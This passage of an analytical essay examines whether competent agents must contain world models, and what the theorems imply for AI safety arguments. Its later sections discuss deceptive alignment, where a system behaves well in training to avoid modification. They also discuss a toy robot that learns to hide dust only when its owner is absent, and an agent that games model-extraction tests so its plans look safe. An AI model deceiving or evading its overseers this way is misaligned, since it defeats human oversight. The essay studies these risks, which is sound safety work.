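Philosophers have argued over a similar question about a much simpler device, James Watt's governor. Watt introduced it in the late 1780s to keep a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

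At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angles are as follows.

| Spindle speed (turns per minute) | Angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 57 | 56.6° |
| 60 | 60.2° |
| 63 | 63.2° |

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder used the governor to illustrate an alternative to the idea that thinking is computing. He contrasted it with an imaginary device that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates how far to move the valve. That device uses representations, but he denied that the governor does. The angle of the governor's arms matches the engine's speed only while the speed is steady, because the arms lag when it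 changes. The arms and the engine also constantly influence each other. Van Gelder thought equations for this mutual influence explain the governor better than a description in which the angle represents the speed.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the valve can't respond to the engine's speed directly. An engineer adds the arms to turn the speed into something that can move a valve. The angle of the arms therefore stands in for the speed in controlling the valve.

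Bechtel's reply is convincing. If someone lifted the arms by hand, the valve would close and the engine would slow down, just as if it had been running too fast. The lag doesn't refute him, because a slow thermometer still indicates the temperature.

But Brooks's claim largely survives even if Bechtel is right. The angle represents a single quantity at roughly the present moment. Nothing in the governor records how the engine's speed would respond to more steam, so the governor couldn't compare two valve settings before trying them. It could also control another engine of similar power without any change. The engineer needs to know more, because a badly matched governor can make the engine surge and slow repeatedly. So a device can contain a representation without having a world model, and this may also be true of Brooks's registers and timers.

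The governor doesn't meet the conditions of the internal model principle either. An engine with a heavier load needs more steam, and the governor supplies it only when its arms hang lower, which happens at a lower speed. The engine might therefore settle at 57 turns per minute instead of 60. Like proportional feedback in the wine cellar, the governor leaves a small error, and it does its job tolerably well without an integrator.

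### How to show that an agent uses a model

To show that an agent uses a model, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the world had changed. Li and colleagues express their definition of a world model as an equation, which for the robot vacuum cleaner is

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where *w* is the living room, α(*w*) the camera's image of it, *f*₁ the part of the network that turns the image into internal activity, *g* the simple function that reads the robot's position from that activity, and φ(*w*) the true position. In practice, they expect the two sides to match only approximately.

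One group of neurons might carry the position while a different group steers the robot, so a causal model has to meet a further condition. Let *f*₂ be the rest of the network, which turns internal activity *z* into motor commands, and let *h* reduce those commands to something simple, such as a left or right turn. There must then be a function φ₂ that predicts the turn from the position alone:

*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

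Li and colleagues recommend checking this even for patterns of activity that no real input would produce. For example, an experimenter could leave the robot by the window, with the camera's image unchanged, and edit its internal activity so that *g* gives a position in front of the sofa. If the robot then turns as if to avoid the sofa, it is using the position.

An interesting model should be learned, a condition that the thermostat failed. It should also be emergent, meaning that no equally simple function could read the robot's position from the network's output. If a network's task were to report the robot's position, it would have to contain that position, so finding it there would not be surprising. The Watt governor passes the causal test, but like the thermostat it has no learned model, because the angle of its arms follows too directly from the engine's speed.

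A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, a model of the world may be spread over several layers, so an edit to one may have no effect because the others still carry the original information. A network may also use a model only in some contexts. Li and colleagues speculate that such local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Brooks could have accepted local models, since he allowed partial models for particular tasks.

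Their definition covers the state of the world but leaves out the effects of actions, which the 2025 theorem is about. It could be extended by finding where the cleaning robot stores its 0.3 chance of crossing the sill and changing that value to 0.6. If the robot calculates its choices from this number, its switching point should move from 3 to 6 for goals with 10 attempts, from 6 to 12 for 20, and from 150 to 300 for 500. In a lookup table, changing one entry would change only one choice. If a single edit shifted all the choices consistently, that would be good evidence that the robot uses a model. Observing its behaviour without the edit couldn't provide this evidence.

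Researchers who run such tests intervene on an agent's supposed world model and conclude that the agent has one if its behaviour adapts correctly. Richens and colleagues warn that this may be circular because, given Richens and Everitt's theorem, expecting an agent to behave well under interventions already assumes that it has a causal model.

The warning applies to a researcher who assumes the correct adaptation, or who picks out a pattern of activity because editing it has the desired effect and then cites that effect as proof. It applies less if the researcher chooses *g* from undisturbed runs and then tests it with edits that weren't used to choose it. Those edits might do nothing or make the robot spin on the spot, so the result is informative if the robot instead acts as though it were somewhere else. This behaviour also differs from what Richens and Everitt assume, because the room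 hasn't changed, and dodging an absent sofa makes the robot's real performance worse.

Researchers have already run tests of this kind on agents with no built-in model. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained by trial and error on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found internal activity that predicted where the agent would later push each box, and they could steer the agent towards a different plan by editing that activity. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover Sokoban, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. But the experiment provides evidence, which the theorem can't, that an agent given no model came to represent future moves and act on them.

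## What the theorems support in arguments about goal-directed AI

Arguments about advanced AI often need a premise about what is inside a system that pursues goals well. The theorems partly support such a premise by showing that a sufficiently competent agent's policy carries information about its environment. But they take the agent's goal as given, and many of the arguments are about goals that an AI develops without anyone specifying them.

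### Selection theorems as a research programme

In September 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem establishes what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. He expected that good enough theorems would largely solve the hardest parts of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

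Wentworth describes an agent by its components, by what passes between them, and by how they relate to the physical system. His main example is the coherence theorems, which show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility. They identify two components, a utility function and a set of probabilities, but show only that the physical system behaves as if it had them.

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't locate the transition probabilities in the machine. Wentworth, who was aware of the problem, listed the good regulator theorem and his own repaired version of it among selection theorems with "various holes", and asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture.

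Predicting a trained agent's internal structure also requires a premise about training. The theorems describe agents that meet a standard, but training may never produce one. If several designs meet the standard, the theorems don't show which one training favours. Wentworth allows for theorems about "broad" optima, which stay good under small changes and which training may therefore be more likely to find. The theorems about world models don't use this idea.

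DragonGod, a reader who reviewed the post, compared selection theorems with a result about sorting. Any program, on any computer, that sorts items by comparing them in pairs has to distinguish every possible order, and each comparison has only two results. Five items have 120 possible orders, so in the worst case the program needs at least seven comparisons. The comparison with sorting is a good one, but it also shows the research programme's limits, because the sorting result establishes how much information a program must gather and leaves its design open.

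DragonGod also doubted that "agent" is the right category for every important system, citing base language models, which learn by predicting text. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover base models unless someone turns them into agents that accept goals.

Wentworth suggested testing existing theorems on real systems, which may be the most useful part of the programme for now. He thought such tests most useful when they fail. A failure may show that a theorem's assumptions don't describe the system, even though its proof is valid.

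### Whether an agent must model its overseers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a trained system with its own goal might behave well during training to avoid modification, then pursue that goal later. One condition for this is that the system can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective. Researchers call this kind of knowledge "situational awareness". The theorems may seem to imply that competent agents have it, because such agents model their environment and overseers are part of that environment.

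Whether overseers are part of the environment depends on the setting in which the agent has shown its competence. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner watches recordings of its work once a month and otherwise leaves it alone. Nothing that happens in the house depends on the recordings, so the robot could achieve every goal there without any information about its owner.

If the owner instead comes in and pauses the robot whenever she hears something break, the pauses are part of the robot's environment. A robot that is competent at enough long goals involving breakages must then encode the probability that a pause follows a breakage. That probability could equally describe a faulty switch, and it doesn't include what the owner wants or why she came in.

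The pause also has to be temporary, because the theorem excludes states from which the agent can't return, such as permanent shutdown. The theorem doesn't cover retraining either, because it applies to a single fixed policy and retraining replaces the policy. Permanent shutdown and retraining are the interventions that matter most in the argument about deception.

The theorems about memory are more helpful, because they cover agents that can't observe everything. Nayebi and Yamin and colleagues showed that an agent's memory must distinguish situations that look the same but call for different actions. Suppose the robot can sweep dust under the rug, which earns 3 points if its owner doesn't notice and loses 3 if she does. Cleaning properly earns nothing. She notices 90% of the time when she is at home and 10% when she is out, and she is at home half the time.

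| Robot's rule | Average points, owner at home | Average points, owner out | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always clean properly** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always hide the dust** | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **Hide it only when she is out** | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Training on these points favours a robot that keeps track of its owner. If she looked under the rug every evening, cleaning properly would always be best, and the theorems would give no reason to expect the robot to track her. So they support the premise that training favours knowledge of oversight when oversight changes which action is best.

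Language models can also learn about overseers from their training text, which describes AI companies, safety tests and training methods. The theorems aren't needed to explain this. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model applies this knowledge to its own situation. Even if it does, deception of this kind also requires a goal that conflicts with the overseers' goals, and the theorems don't imply that a model has one.

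### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

Some safety proposals require an accurate model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a verifier check an AI system against a world model and a specification of what counts as safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system that explains and predicts the world without acting in it.

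Richens and colleagues consider it a major obstacle that agents trained without an explicit model may become capable in environments that people can't yet model. They suggest extracting a model of the environment from the agent. The guaranteed accuracy of that model improves as the agent becomes more competent at long goals, which is where they expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) to matter most.

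The number of goals needed depends on the size of the environment. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, there are |*A*||*S*|² combinations of state, action and next state. If each goal involves *n* attempts and the outsider tries *n* thresholds for each combination, the outsider needs *n*|*A*||*S*|² goals. Halving the range of possible thresholds with each question reduces this number. The following figures are for 5 actions and 50 attempts, which give a goal depth of 101.

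| Environment | Combinations | Goals, trying each threshold | Goals, halving the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 states** | 2,000 | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| **625 states** | 2 million | 98 million | 12 million |
| **20 yes/no facts (about a million states)** | 5.5 trillion | 270 trillion | 33 trillion |

Keeping the goal depth below 50 would allow 24 attempts, so the first environment would take 48,000 goals. A computer program could choose a first action for 100,000 goals fairly quickly. But an environment with 20 yes/no facts, barely enough to describe a kitchen, would take trillions of goals, which is impractical.

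An outsider who knows which transitions are impossible can skip them. In a maze of 625 cells where each move leads to a neighbouring cell or nowhere, at most 15,625 combinations remain, and testing them by halving takes about 94,000 goals. Extraction is then feasible, but only because the outsider already knows the layout.

Researchers have tested extraction in small simulated environments. *World Models in Pieces* reports an experiment in a maze of 625 cells. When the researchers put a key and a door at transitions where they had certified the agent's model, the agent consistently found near-optimal routes to them. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent planned with an explicit model built from its experience, so the experiment shows that certification can find the reliable parts of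 such a model. But certification needs the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it can't help overseers who know much less about the environment than the agent does, the case that worries Richens and colleagues.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes world modelling as a crucial piece missing from work on general agents. It cites a 2025 proof that general agents must have learned a world model, then trains a language model to simulate seven kinds of interactive environment. The proof supports this approach only indirectly, because it doesn't depend on how the agent is trained.

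*Model What Matters* (2026) describes earlier language-agent research that used a learned world model as a separate simulator or planner. More recent methods train the model and the agent's policy together. The paper's method does this too, but keeps only the feedback useful for later decisions. Overseers can inspect such models without an extraction procedure. However, an agent could predict accurately when asked and still choose its actions on some other basis.

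Checking a long plan also requires more accuracy than making a single prediction. Suppose an extracted model gives each of 50 independent steps a 0.99 probability of being safe. The model then gives the whole plan a 0.61 probability of being safe. If the true probability for each step is 0.98, the plan's probability is only 0.36. With δ at 0.1, the 2025 theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.01 in a probability of 0.99 only if the agent meets the standard at a goal depth of about 220. Because the theorem excludes irreversible events, it gives no guarantee about the accidents that a safety check most needs to catch.

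Finally, extraction requires the agent to pursue the test goals sincerely. An agent that has its own goals and knows something about its overseers could instead give answers that make its plans look safe. It would then fail the theorem's standard of competence, but an outsider who saw only the answers might not know this. Extraction is therefore least trustworthy for the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

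### Predicting decisions in a new setting

Even if extraction works perfectly and the outsider knows that the agent correctly predicts the effects of all its decisions in its usual environment, the outsider may be unable to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that the agent has a causal model and chooses what it considers best.

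In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and can predict how well each works for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models make the same predictions for the usual patients but different predictions for the new ones.

| Treatment | Success, usual patients | Success, new patients, first model | Success, new patients, second model |
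|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **B** | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. Nobody could tell which model the AI had by looking at its decisions about the usual patients and their results.

This is because only 40% of the usual patients naturally have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A for half. For the other 60%, the records don't show what would happen if the drug changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for B, A would work for all of that 60% and B for none. B would succeed in 40% of all patients and A in 80%, so B could be worse by 40 percentage points.

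If 90% of the usual patients had this blood pressure and the treatments worked as well for them as before, B would succeed in at least 90% of cases and A in at most 55%. The outsider could then rule out A. So prediction is easier when the new setting resembles conditions that were already common.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns that some part of its environment will change, but nobody knows how, the outsider can't rule out any decision the AI might make. Seeing the AI's behaviour in several environments narrows the possibilities. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires the agent's responses to a huge range of interventions.

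Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in its usual environment. The medical AI's behaviour is the same whether it believes that choosing B over A harms nobody or that it harms up to 40% of patients, meaning those whom A would have cured and B will not. Bellot and colleagues also show that an outsider can never conclude from behaviour alone that an AI intends to be unfair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

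They conclude that designing and inferring world models is important for safety. That follows if researchers can obtain a causal model, but much of this uncertainty would remain if they had only the transition probabilities from the 2025 theorem.

### Goals that nobody gave the agent

In the theorems, "goal-directed" means only that the agent achieves the goals it receives. An agent could meet the 2025 standard and have no aims between instructions. It could also have an aim of its own and follow instructions because doing so currently serves that aim.

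Inferring goals and beliefs together is much harder. If a robot bets that a door will open, it may want to win and think the door will open, or it may want to lose and think the door will stay shut. If we assume the robot is competent, we could find out which by offering it a choice between two lottery tickets with known chances of winning, because a robot that wants to win would take the ticket with the better chance.

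Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers robots that may not be competent. A robot that wants to win and always chooses well behaves exactly like one that wants to lose and always chooses badly. Both also behave like a robot that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. More observations can't tell them apart, because all three behave the same in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the competence barely lengthens the description, so the wrong explanation can be about as simple as the right one.

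Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned a substitute for the goal its trainers measured. Outsiders who don't know how the two goals are related can't infer what the AI will do in a new setting, so they have to assume something about the link. Suppose that at least 90% of the medical AI's treatments that succeed by the trainers' measure also succeed by the AI's own. Its estimates of how well the two treatments work for the new patients could then differ by anything from 64 percentage points in favour of A to 82 in favour of B. If the AI had learned the original goal, the difference could still be anything from 40 points in favour of A to 80 in favour of B. A close link between the goals therefore makes prediction only somewhat worse, but researchers would need evidence for the link.

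The theorems offer little support to arguments that capable AI will pursue dangerous goals. A good model of the world would help an agent pursue almost any goal, harmful or harmless, so having one is no evidence about which goal the agent has.

### Whether the difficulty of modelling the world limits AI

If producing a general agent is at least as hard as learning to model the world accurately, the difficulty of modelling the world limits AI. Richens and colleagues expect this limit to be severe, because the world is complex and unpredictable and there is limited data about it.

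The theorem supports the comparison between the two tasks but doesn't show how difficult either one is. It also applies to agents with a guaranteed level of performance at every goal up to some depth. An AI system could change the economy without such a guarantee, which people lack too. *World Models in Pieces* points out that success at realistic web tasks often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting a checkout form. An agent that models those steps well can be useful even if it is badly wrong about most of the web.

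Nor can benchmark results show how close current systems are to the theorem's standard. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. This differs from the theorem's standard in several ways:

- **Averages:** A system that completes half the tasks may always fail at some achievable ones, which makes δ equal to 1.
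- **Best possible performance:** A 50% success rate means low regret if nobody could do better than 55%, and high regret if the task is easy.
- **Length:** Hours of human work don't measure goal depth. A programmer may spend a day finding one error, which is a single sub-goal.
- **Feedback:** An agent working on a long task can usually run its program, read the error message and try again, which the goals in the proof don't allow.

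Even if an agent is guaranteed to achieve every goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, that might not be enough to recover accurate probabilities from its behavior. At a depth of 101, the theorem would guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of a true probability of 0.5, but only if the agent doesn't randomize its choices.

The theorems limit which agents can be guaranteed to succeed at long, unfamiliar tasks, which matters to anyone who wants that assurance. They don't tell us what an agent can do without the guarantee. Rising scores on long tasks therefore don't establish that a system has an accurate general model, nor can we infer from gaps in its model that its scores will stop rising.

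### The argument about machine consciousness

The good regulator theorem doesn't establish that a machine that regulates its environment must contain a model of it. Some writers cite the theorem for this claim, from which they conclude that such a machine must have some form of experience.

The 2025 theorem would be a better starting point, since an agent that meets its standard does encode a detailed model. But a lookup table could encode the same model as an agent that plans, and few people would say that looking up answers is enough for experience. The theorem about attributed beliefs is even less suitable, because different observers can attribute different models to the same thermostat, and whether something has experiences presumably doesn't depend on the observer.

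*From Maps to Metabolism* makes a similar point against the view that computation is enough for a mind. It holds that any computational description depends on an observer's choices, such as where the system ends and what counts as one of its states. It adds that a weather model isn't a storm, however accurate its forecast. Someone who believes that minds are computations will reject the comparison, because on that view simulating a mind produces one. But the argument for machine consciousness would then depend entirely on that belief, and the theorem would add nothing to it.
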